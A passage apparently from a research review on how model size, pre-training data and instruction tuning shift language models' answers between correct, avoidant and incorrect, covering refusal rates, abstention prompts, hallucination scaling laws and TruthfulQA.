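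An earlier study of moral dilemmas, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), counted invalid answers and refusals separately. Smaller models gave more invalid answers. Three small tuned models also had fairly high refusal rates, including the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOMz model that Zhou and colleagues later tested. Small models usually refused with a bare "I cannot", while most refusals from GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's PaLM 2 referred to the specific dilemma. Even an explicit refusal from a small model is therefore weak evidence that it recognised a difficulty.

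Refusals can also become rarer in larger models for reasons unrelated to knowledge. When *My Answer is C* (2024) tested Llama 2 chat models on sensitive topics, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 51.4% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter model less than 10%. Both models are in Zhou and colleagues' scaling analysis. Sums and anagrams rarely raise ethical concerns, so a drop in ethical refusals probably explains only a small part of the fall in avoidance there.

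### How the label changes the trend

Suppose a small base model answers 5% of questions correctly, avoids 60% and gets 35% wrong, while a larger one answers 20% correctly, avoids 25% and gets 55% wrong. Suppose also that two thirds of each model's avoidance is non-conforming output. The table shows three ways to treat that output.

| Illustrative treatment of non-conforming output | i, small model | i, larger model | Change in points | u, small model | u, larger model |
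|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as avoidance | 35.0% | 55.0% | +20.0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Leave it out of the total | 58.3% | 66.0% | +7.7 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Count it as error | 75.0% | 71.7% | −3.3 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The outputs are the same in every row, but errors rise by 20 points under one rule and fall slightly under another. If r is the share of avoidance that a grader relabels as error, the new error rate is i + r × a. The rise in errors disappears when

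r = Δi / (Δi + Δc),

where Δi and Δc are the increases in incorrect and correct answers from the small model to the larger one. In the example this is 20/35, or 57%.

The conditional error rate is less sensitive to the label. Relabelling changes u to u′, where

1 − u′ = (1 − r) × (1 − u).

Let r be the share of a model's avoidant answers that were really failed attempts, and u the share of its incorrect and avoidant answers that are incorrect. If r is the same for both models and below 1, u still rises with model size, though by less. But r is probably higher for small models, since Ivgi and colleagues found that larger base models keep to a task's format more often. If r were 80% for the small model and 40% for the larger one, errors would fall from 83% of answers in the small model to 65% in the larger one, and u would fall from 0.87 to 0.81.

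Relabelling could affect the results for the tuned models too. Their avoidance fell with compute, but their errors did not. If their error rate was flat, relabelling even a small, constant share of their avoidant answers as errors would make it decline with compute.

### What the user sees

One argument for the original labels is that they reflect what happens to the user. Someone who asks for a sum and gets another exercise instead of the answer can see that the model has failed, whereas participants in Zhou and colleagues' second survey often accepted wrong answers.

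The example can include this difference by assigning 1 unit of harm to a wrong answer and w units to a non-conforming output, ignoring deliberate abstentions. For every 100 questions, the small model then does 35 + 40w units of harm and the larger one 55 + 16.7w. The larger model does less harm only if w is above 0.86, so a visible failure would have to be almost as harmful as a hidden one. This comparison leaves out the larger model's 15 extra correct answers. If they are counted and visible failures do no harm, the larger model is better only if the benefit of a correct answer is more than 1.33 times the harm of a wrong one.

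The reply supports the claim that users would receive more plausible errors from the larger model, however a grader labels the other responses, but it does not show that the smaller model was more cautious. A developer who wants a model to abstain cannot achieve this by using a smaller base model, because most of the additional avoidant answers would be irrelevant text.

### Grading and guessing

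Base models also make grading harder, because their answers may be surrounded by unrelated text. Zhou and colleagues capped the length of each output, for example at 72 tokens for anagrams and 256 for addition. They estimate that the caps left room for the answer in about 99% of cases, so few outputs can have counted as avoidant because they were cut short. They used the default stopping conditions, so a base model may have added further questions and answers after its first, and the grading rules would then have had to pick out the relevant answer.

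A language model could do the grading instead, but it would make mistakes too. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. They checked it only on responses from tuned models, whose abstentions are probably easier to recognise than a base model's. The best evidence would come from recounting the avoidant answers in Zhou and colleagues' data by type. This is feasible because the repository that Ecosyste.ms describes includes the outputs and the grading rules.

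Guessing affects only the science benchmark, where a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. When a model guesses on such questions instead of avoiding them, it gains on average one correct answer for every three errors. Zhou and colleagues subtract a quarter of the non-avoidant answers when they calculate difficulty concordance, but they describe no such correction in their methods for the shares in the scaling analysis. A correction would not remove the rise in errors. If every wrong answer is a random guess, there is one lucky guess for every three errors, so the total share of guesses is 4/3 × i, where i is the share of incorrect answers. This total rises whenever i does.

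The choice of questions may matter more. Andreas Kaltenbrunner argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) that anagrams, sums and geographical questions are particularly hard for language models, and doubts that many people use the models for such tasks. Wrong answers have more room to increase alongside correct ones when questions are hard, while the same drop in avoidance on easier questions could produce mostly correct answers.

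### The compute axis

Among the base models, only LLaMA-13b and the BLOOM family have listed compute values more than 4% away from the standard estimate.

| Base model | Listed compute (FLOPs) | 6 × N × D | Listed value / estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-13b | 4.55 × 10²² | 7.80 × 10²² | 0.58 |
| BLOOM-560m | 1.83 × 10²¹ | 1.17 × 10²¹ | 1.56 |
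| BLOOM-7b | 2.32 × 10²² | 1.48 × 10²² | 1.56 |
| BLOOM-176b | 5.77 × 10²³ | 3.87 × 10²³ | 1.49 |

Using the estimate for all 17 base models changes their order in only two places. BLOOM-1b1 drops just below GPT-3 babbage, and BLOOM-176b drops below LLaMA-65b. LLaMA-13b keeps its rank. The BLOOM values all shrink by nearly the same factor, so the slope within that family hardly changes. Errors in the compute values therefore cannot explain why wrong answers became more common.

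The spacing of the models is a greater weakness. GPT-3 has no model between 1.2 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and BLOOM has none between 2.3 × 10²² and 5.8 × 10²³. Only LLaMA models fall in the middle of the compute range. The eight base models with the least compute all belong to GPT-3 or BLOOM, and seven of the other nine are LLaMA models. A line fitted to all 17 could therefore partly reflect differences in training text between families.

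Trends within a family avoid that problem, but they are based on few models. BLOOM has six sizes, and five lie within a 13-fold range of compute. The largest used 25 times as much compute as the second largest, so it strongly influences the slope.

### What happens when the prompt offers a way out

Zhou and colleagues used no system prompt, so they measured only how often models avoided answering without being invited to. This is a reasonable test of ordinary use, since few people tell a chatbot when to decline, but it does not measure how often a model would abstain if invited to.

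An invitation can change the result greatly. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option had these average effects:

| Logic problems | c | a | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false only | 79.4% | none offered | 20.6% |
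| "Unknown" also offered | 59.5% | 34.5% | 6.0% |

The error rates are calculated from the other columns by counting every answer that is neither correct nor "Unknown" as wrong. Errors fell by more than two thirds, but the models lost about four correct answers for every three errors they avoided. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

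The extra abstentions came partly from uncertainty and partly from habit. When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems on which models had abstained, the models got 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they couldn't solve a problem, they could solve about 32% of these. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. In one response, a model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

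Still, the models chose "Unknown" for 85% of the problems whose conclusion was undetermined, compared with 34.5% of those with a definite answer. They also chose it more often when a problem needed more steps of reasoning (rank correlation 0.32). In Zhou and colleagues' study, difficulty had little bearing on how often models avoided answering uninvited.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a gentler invitation to abstain, a system prompt that described situations in which a model should not give a definite answer, such as when a question has a false premise or lacks information. With this prompt, models abstained on more of the questions that called for it, and the share of abstentions that were unwarranted did not increase significantly. The downside of inviting models to abstain therefore depends on the form of the invitation and on the questions.

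Ling and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes, each in a base and a tuned version. When "Unknown" was an option, larger base models chose it more often and larger tuned models less often, until the two rates nearly met. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite trend for base models.

This comparison is the closest yet to a direct test, but it has several weaknesses. Every problem had a definite answer, so a higher rate of "Unknown" does not show better judgement. Larger base models may simply be better at choosing one of the listed options. Size is also a poor guide to compute here, because one of the four models is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token.

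Larger tuned models do not always abstain less than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on 20 sets of questions, and found that size had almost no effect on how often the models abstained when they should have.

### Base models that decline

Some base models refuse requests explicitly. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests and looked for responses that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

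Two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, came out after ChatGPT, so their training text may include chatbot refusals. The third, LLaMA-7b, is also one of Zhou and colleagues' base models. Its web text predates ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests, often in short, blunt statements. Kissane and colleagues also strengthened a pattern in its internal activity that they had linked to harmful requests. The model then often declined by claiming that it did not understand or was not capable, which they call an "incompetent refusal". These refusals came from strengthening the pattern linked to harm, not from questions beyond the model's knowledge, even though they sound like epistemic abstention.

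How often a base model refuses depends heavily on the text it is continuing. According to a reply below the post, a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, without mentioning refusal. The model was probably imitating how such an assistant would respond. Zhou and colleagues' prompts had no such introduction, so they may have led to fewer refusals than these models could produce.

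A model can decline a harmful request without knowing the limits of its own knowledge, and the evidence that base models know those limits is more mixed. Kadavath and colleagues could train base models to predict which questions they would answer correctly, but their largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely when that was correct. Base models can thus write an abstention, and some have information that would help them decide when to abstain. It remains uncertain whether they abstain at the right times without further training, and whether scale helps.

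### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive test would use one family of open base models, with many sizes trained on the same text and copies saved throughout training. Pythia meets these conditions, but its largest model was trained with only about 2 × 10²² operations, while Zhou and colleagues' comparison extends to 8 × 10²³. The test would therefore also need a larger family built in the same way.

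Each model would answer the same questions with and without an explicit "I don't know" option. The prompt would include a few solved examples, some ending in "I don't know", to show the base models the format. Other prompts would replace the option with an irrelevant word, as Ling and colleagues did, to measure how much of the option's use does not depend on its meaning. Graders would count deliberate abstentions separately from non-conforming output, and the researchers would track how the response to each question changes from one model to the next.

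If only non-conforming output declined with scale, the rise in errors would largely reflect how outputs are labelled. If larger models also answered "I don't know" less often on questions they could not answer, that would support the view that scale turns avoidance into error. If scale adds self-knowledge, abstentions should increasingly fall on the questions a model gets wrong when it has to answer. If incentives matter most, the abstention rate should depend mainly on the examples in the prompt and on later tuning, and much less on size.

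The same data could show how many errors each model could avoid if its low-confidence answers were withheld. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025), by a co-author of the *Nature* article, tests a LLaMA model on addition and replaces every answer below a chosen confidence threshold with "I don't know". Repeating this at every size, with thresholds set so that all models abstain equally often, would show whether larger models are better at identifying their own errors, even if they never abstain unprompted.

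## What pre-training data does to each kind of answer

All Pythia models were trained on the same text, so differences between them reflect their size and the length of their training. Developers building a larger model, however, usually also collect more text, filter it differently and repeat some parts. These choices affect which facts a model can recall, what it writes when it cannot recall one, and how many examples of people admitting ignorance it learns from.

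### How often a fact appears

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy depends on the number of training documents about a fact. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The count is rough, because in a sample of 300 of the counted documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

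The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant pre-training documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents but changed little on questions that had few, because both versions did badly on those.

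Larger models recall more rare facts, but the gains are slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models closely follows a straight line in the logarithm of their size,

c ≈ p + q × log N,

where p and q are fitted constants (R² = 0.98). Extending the line to human accuracy gives a model with 10¹⁸ parameters according to the paper's analysis, or 10¹⁵ according to its introduction. Even the lower number is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model in the fit, so neither is a reliable forecast. Collecting more web text may not help much either, because the same facts tend to be rare everywhere. Across five large text collections, the rank correlations between the document counts were 0.87 to 0.97.

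A recent law combines size and frequency in one equation. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against publication databases. Their measure of quality gives partial credit, for example for a real title with the wrong year. The law is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

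where P is the number of parameters and S the number of scholarly works on the topic. It explains 60% of the variation among 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and 74% to 94% within single families. Near the middle of the curve, ten times the parameters raise quality by about 0.22 in three of the four families, and ten times the literature raises it by about 0.08.

This law is close to a scaling law for errors, because the models hardly ever abstained. The prompt told them to provide only the list. They supplied 98% of the requested references, and only one model refused, on one topic. Low quality therefore mostly meant invented or garbled references. If the prompt had allowed the same models to stop after three references they were sure of, their error rate might have been very different.

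Better training methods do not seem to have weakened the link between a model's size and its knowledge of rare facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on questions about increasingly obscure facts, and found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Newer models did about as well as older ones of the same size, with accuracy changing by a statistically insignificant 0.13 percentage points a month. If factual knowledge had improved as quickly as general ability per parameter, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li argues that a model can learn more compact ways to reason, but it has to store a fact like the founding year of an obscure museum because it can't infer the year from anything else.

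The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) likewise describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent, even though scaling has improved average performance. This evidence only partly supports the view that scale reduces errors by adding knowledge. Larger models know more, but each gain in knowledge of obscure facts requires a large increase in size, and users can always ask about something more obscure.

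### How many facts fit into a model

Researchers measure capacity directly by training models on facts they have made up or counted. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated short biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with attributes such as birth date, university and employer chosen at random. This makes the amount of information easy to calculate. A birth city drawn from a list of 200 carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. One person's attributes together carry 47.6 bits.

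Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. The number of layers and their width made little difference. For a model with N parameters and a capacity of b bits per parameter, the number of people it can store is therefore roughly

people ≈ b × N / 47.6.

A model with 1 billion parameters could store information on about 42 million people after 1,000 exposures (2 × 10⁹ / 47.6) and about 21 million after 100. This estimate leaves out the small amount of information needed for the names.

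Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts from a table of companies. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts of which a model can memorise at least 95%. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, and with the number of passes over the data, T, it followed

F(T) = F* − k × e^(−mT),

where F* is the capacity after unlimited training, and k and m are constants. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, the models memorised almost nothing accurately. From a similar experiment on Wikidata, a public database, Lu and colleagues estimate that memorising its 15 billion facts would take 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes, or about 67 parameters per fact. This extrapolates a long way from models of at most half a billion parameters.

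Developers usually train a model on the same web text only once or a few times, but even one pass can include a well-known fact thousands of times in different words. Rare facts appear only occasionally, and Lu and colleagues found that facts learned later overwrote earlier ones, which makes rare facts even harder to retain. The models also memorised a fact and its reverse, such as a company's registration number and the company that has that number, as if they were unrelated.

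Other experiments also find that capacity is proportional to size, but they give different constants. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits per parameter on a task with random labels. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that capacity grows as a power of size with an exponent of about 1 in both one-layer and twelve-layer models. An estimate of how many facts a commercial model holds could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of four, even before allowing for what else the model has to learn.

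In mixture-of-experts models, only the active parameters count towards training compute, but Li found that total parameters predict factual accuracy better than active parameters do (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41). Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model of the same total size, although it used less than 9% of its parameters at a time. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a great deal in c on factual questions.

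### Facts that a model has only half learned

None of these laws describes what a model writes when it has not stored a fact. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) studied these errors in models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, trained on facts that each consisted of a subject, a relation and an object. Given a subject and a relation, the model had to supply the object, and any object not listed in the training data counted as a hallucination. The format did not allow "I don't know", so i = 1 − c.

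Larger models and longer training gave fewer errors on a fixed set of facts. But when the number of facts increased from about 6.5 million to 65 million, a model of the same size trained for the same time made more errors. In ordinary scaling laws, more text lowers the loss because what a model learns from one sentence helps it predict others. But learning the name of the third track on an album helps it predict almost nothing else, so each new fact mainly takes up capacity that could store other facts.

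A model with a higher error rate may still have learned more facts. If a model got 40% of the 65 million facts wrong, it would still get 39 million right, six times as many as the smaller set contains. But a user who asked about a random fact from the training data would get a wrong answer more often. Developers normally increase model size and data together, so the net effect on errors depends on whether capacity grows faster than the number of facts.

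The models also made errors on facts that appeared many times in their training data. With the smaller dataset, the largest model still got about 5% of its training facts wrong after the longest training. Always choosing the most probable token reduced this to about 1.5%, but the model then produced fewer of the right answers to questions that had several. Every model had an error rate of at least 50% on facts outside the training data. A model needed at least 20 passes over the data to approach the minimum error rate for its size, and training this long eventually made the models worse on unseen facts. To keep errors on training facts to 5% or less, a model had to be about ten times larger than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends for that amount of data.

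Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to identify hallucinations from a model's output or its internal activity. Larger detectors worked better, but larger models' errors were harder to detect, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure tends to fall as errors become rarer, even if the detector distinguishes correct from incorrect answers equally well, so rarity may account for part of the decline. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model's remaining errors become easier to catch as it grows.

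### Frequent facts that crowd out rare ones

A model can also give a wrong answer because a more common fact resembles the one in the question. In an example from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked to name a famous singer in North Korea and answered Kim Jong Un, a politician, because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

To measure this effect, the researchers trained models on pairs of statements that share most of their wording but have different endings, and made one statement more frequent than the other. They then compared two probabilities. RR is the probability that the model completes the frequent statement correctly, and HR is the probability that it gives the same ending to the rare statement, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

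R = HR / RR.

If a model completes the frequent statement correctly 90% of the time and wrongly gives its ending to the rare one 45% of the time, R is 0.5. The fitted law has three parts:

- R = α log(P / P₀), where P is how many times more frequent the common statement is.
- R = β log(L / L₀), where L is the length of the shared and distinctive wording together, divided by the length of the distinctive wording.
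- R = γ log(S / S₀), where S is the size of the model.

P₀, L₀ and S₀ are constants, and each part holds when the other two variables stay fixed. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, linked these errors to imbalance and length. The 2025 law adds model size, with larger models producing the common fact in place of the rare one more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models compress text more efficiently and absorb the rare pattern into the common one.

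This seems to contradict Hron and colleagues, who found fewer errors in larger models, but every fact in their data appeared equally often. The overshadowing experiment also trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on only roughly 20 million tokens. The largest model therefore had hundreds of parameters per token, whereas commercial models train on many tokens per parameter. The experiment's size comparison also mixes several model families. When models were fine-tuned on other invented facts, the law predicted their errors with an average relative error of 8%, but this does not show that it holds for models trained on ordinary amounts of web text.

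On real text, larger models handle rare facts better overall, as Kandpal and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both found. Overshadowing is better evidence that some errors occur even when the model has the necessary information. Zhang and colleagues devised a text-generation method that detects neglected words in a prompt and gives them more weight. Without further training, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on their test from 21.6% to 49.5%. Adding capacity alone would not necessarily fix such errors.

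### Common falsehoods

Some errors accurately imitate the training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition or misconception. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a harmless remark about mirrors reflecting light, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

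In most of the families tested, the largest models were the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. But Lin and colleagues count any answer that avoids a false statement as truthful, including "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks. Their measure is therefore c + a, which Zhou and colleagues call prudence. The fall could come from less avoidance, and larger models did give more informative answers.

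The published percentages allow a rough division into the three outcomes, if "true and informative" stands for correct.

| TruthfulQA | c | a | i | u = i/(a+i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a "helpful" prompt | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Human participant | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The human participant had a conditional error rate similar to GPT-3's but made a seventh as many errors, almost entirely because they knew more.

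Less avoidance cannot explain the whole trend, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid answering. The choice of questions may explain some of it. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and discarding those it consistently got right. However, the trend also appeared in other model families, and larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure. Imitation is therefore a plausible cause, and its effect would grow as models got better at predicting text.

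The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for more tasks on which larger models do worse, received 99 submissions and gave awards to 11. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the winners in *Inverse Scaling* and attribute only one to imitation of undesirable patterns in training text. In several others, the prompt conflicts with something the model had memorised. In Memo Trap, for example, the model has to end a famous quotation with a different word from the usual one, and larger models more often gave the usual word. This error resembles overshadowing, and Zhang and colleagues used a version of the task to test their remedy.

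Some of these trends later reversed. On several of the winning tasks, Google's PaLM models got worse with size before improving at the largest scale. On another task, which tested whether models ignore instructions inserted into a prompt, performance improved and then declined. An appendix to "TruthfulQA" reports better results from newer models that used additional training or web search, although they still did far worse than people. Inverse scaling over a limited range is therefore weak evidence of whether much larger models will do better or worse.

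### Errors during a single training run

Comparing only finished models can miss changes that happen during training. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested the eight Pythia models at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. They used two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and ten tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize.

Accuracy on both versions of TruthfulQA fell during training, and it fell faster in larger models. The same happened on three other tasks, including Memo Trap. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, became less accurate on eight of the twelve tasks. It was among the best models at one of these, copying a sentence with its spelling mistake intact, until its performance dropped late in training. All the tasks offered a fixed set of options, so any fall in accuracy meant an equal rise in errors.

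The researchers chose tasks known for inverse scaling, so the study cannot show how common such declines are. It does rule out differences in training text as the cause. Its results, together with those of Ivgi and colleagues, who asked Pythia models for lists of facts, suggest that a single training run can add facts, reduce avoidance and strengthen misconceptions while the loss falls.

### Quality, repetition and mixture

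The proportion of useful text matters as well as the amount. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk" for every token of biography, the model's capacity for biographies fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each biography. A drop that large would reduce the number of people the 1-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate could store from 21 million to about 1 million. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of two, or about 10 million people. A website's address at the top of a page might have a similar effect. Junk did much less damage with 1,000 exposures.

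*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes sudden changes in how much a model learns as it grows or as the share of knowledge-rich text in its training data increases. It also reports that the threshold frequency for learning a fact follows a power law in model size. If models barely learn facts below that threshold, tests on small models may not predict how a larger one will perform on them.

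More repetition looks like an obvious remedy for rare facts, but it has a cost. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, extended Hoffmann and colleagues' equation to repeated text. In its simplest form, the new law is

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U,

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and P a fitted constant. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which means learning the particular text so closely that predictions on new text suffer. It grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to the text. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues' equation recommends ten passes with 700 million parameters. A fuller version of the new law recommends three passes with 2.2 billion, and this configuration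 predicted new text better.

Hron and colleagues needed 20 or more passes over the training data to minimise errors on individual facts, so the schedule that gives the lowest loss may be a poor one for learning rare facts. Rewriting the text could ease this conflict by repeating the facts in different words. Allen-Zhu and Li found that presenting each biography in many different wordings did not reduce the model's capacity and sometimes increased it. However, a model that does the rewriting may introduce false details, which would also become training data.

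Filtering and rewriting also change the scaling curves. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web collection that differed in how the text had been filtered, deduplicated or rewritten. These treatments changed both the coefficients and the exponents of the fitted laws, so the dataset with the lowest loss at a small scale might not have the lowest loss at a larger one. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varied by orders of magnitude. Mixtures of natural and rewritten text consistently did better than either alone.

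The mixture also influences which subjects and users benefit most from scale. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three pre-training datasets and tracked the ratio between the losses on two kinds of text. On one dataset, loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and technology questions at 10¹⁸ operations, but within 5% at 10²⁰. But Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind American English as compute increased, and varieties of English with more speakers online improved faster.

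All three of these large studies fit their laws to loss. They show that a scaling curve depends on the pre-training text, but they don't show whether better text replaces errors with correct answers, replaces them with abstentions, or does neither.

### What web text can teach about abstention

Web text contains admissions of ignorance that a base model can imitate. People write "I don't know" in forums and interviews, encyclopedias list some dates as unknown, and recent collections include chatbot replies that decline to answer. Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt had a large effect on GPT-3's truthfulness but little effect on its share of answers that were both true and informative. The prompt must therefore have moved answers mainly between avoidant (a) and incorrect (i), while the correct share (c) stayed about the same.

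It is much harder to learn from such text when to abstain. An "I don't know" on a web page reflects what its writer knew, which may have little to do with what the model has stored. Suppose a collection describes 1,000 obscure people and lists 50 of their birthdays as unknown. A model asked for the birthday of someone missing from the collection should abstain every time if it lacks the fact. A calibrated base model would instead answer "unknown" about 5% of the time and otherwise give a date, which would almost always be wrong.

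The mismatch may be only partial, because people probably admit ignorance more often about obscure subjects, and models also learn fewer facts about those. A base model could therefore learn to associate obscurity with "I don't know". The scores that Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce seem to have relied largely on how difficult a question is in general. But many web pages about obscure subjects are written by people who know them well and write confidently. A model would learn that confident style from these pages, on the subjects where it has learned the fewest facts.

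None of the training experiments described above added expressions of uncertainty to pre-training text and measured the effect on abstention. The datasets of Hron and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Allen-Zhu and Li consist of plain statements of fact, so their models had no admissions of ignorance to learn from. The fictional biographies would suit such an experiment. Researchers could state that some people's employers are unknown, then ask the model about those people, people whose employers appeared only once, and people who never appeared. If the model answered "unknown" only for people whose biographies said so, it would just have memorised those statements. If it also answered "unknown" for people who never appeared, pre-training text could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer.

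## What instruction tuning and reinforcement learning do to each kind of answer

Anything a base model learns about abstention is a by-product of predicting web text. During tuning, developers choose which responses the model imitates and which outputs to reward, so they have more direct control over whether it answers, guesses or declines. Zhou and colleagues found that tuned models gave fewer avoidant and more incorrect answers than the matching base models. Experiments that change one part of the tuning at a time show how tuning can cause this shift and how developers can reverse it.

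### Learning the form of an answer

Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example questions paired with the responses it should give. A model needs few examples to learn the form of a response. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama 3 base models on school mathematics problems and on questions that take several steps of reasoning. They used GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with thousands more.

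Tuning probably eliminates non-conforming output before other kinds of avoidance. After light tuning, a model that used to write a second exercise instead of solving the first will give an answer, but answering correctly takes much more training. Many of the responses that stop being avoidant at that stage should therefore be incorrect.

A grader who judges responses by their style can miss incorrect answers. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,000 general chatbot examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The chatbot copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses, it chose the chatbot copy's 84.4% of the time. Training on such preferences would often reward wrong answers that read well.

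### Training on facts the model does not know

Example responses usually contain facts, some of which will be new to the model. Several researchers had suspected that training on such facts teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and questions built from Wikidata. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if all the answers were wrong. About 36% of the questions were in this class. One was "Where is Benedict located?" The answer is Hubbard County, but the model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

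The researchers then built tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it did worse on a separate set of test questions. Its test accuracy, in percent, closely followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model had learned, as shares of the whole tuning set (R² = 0.86). By this formula, a model that had learned a set of only known facts would score about 44%, and one that had learned a set of only unknown facts about 29%.

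Tuning on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it already knew. When the tuning set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the base model had reliably answered was 95.6% if training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes over the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of the harm.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model struggles to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response such questions usually get. It then gives the same kind of response to unfamiliar questions after training. If every training example gives a definite answer, the model will give one too, even when it lacks the fact.

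To test this, they tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
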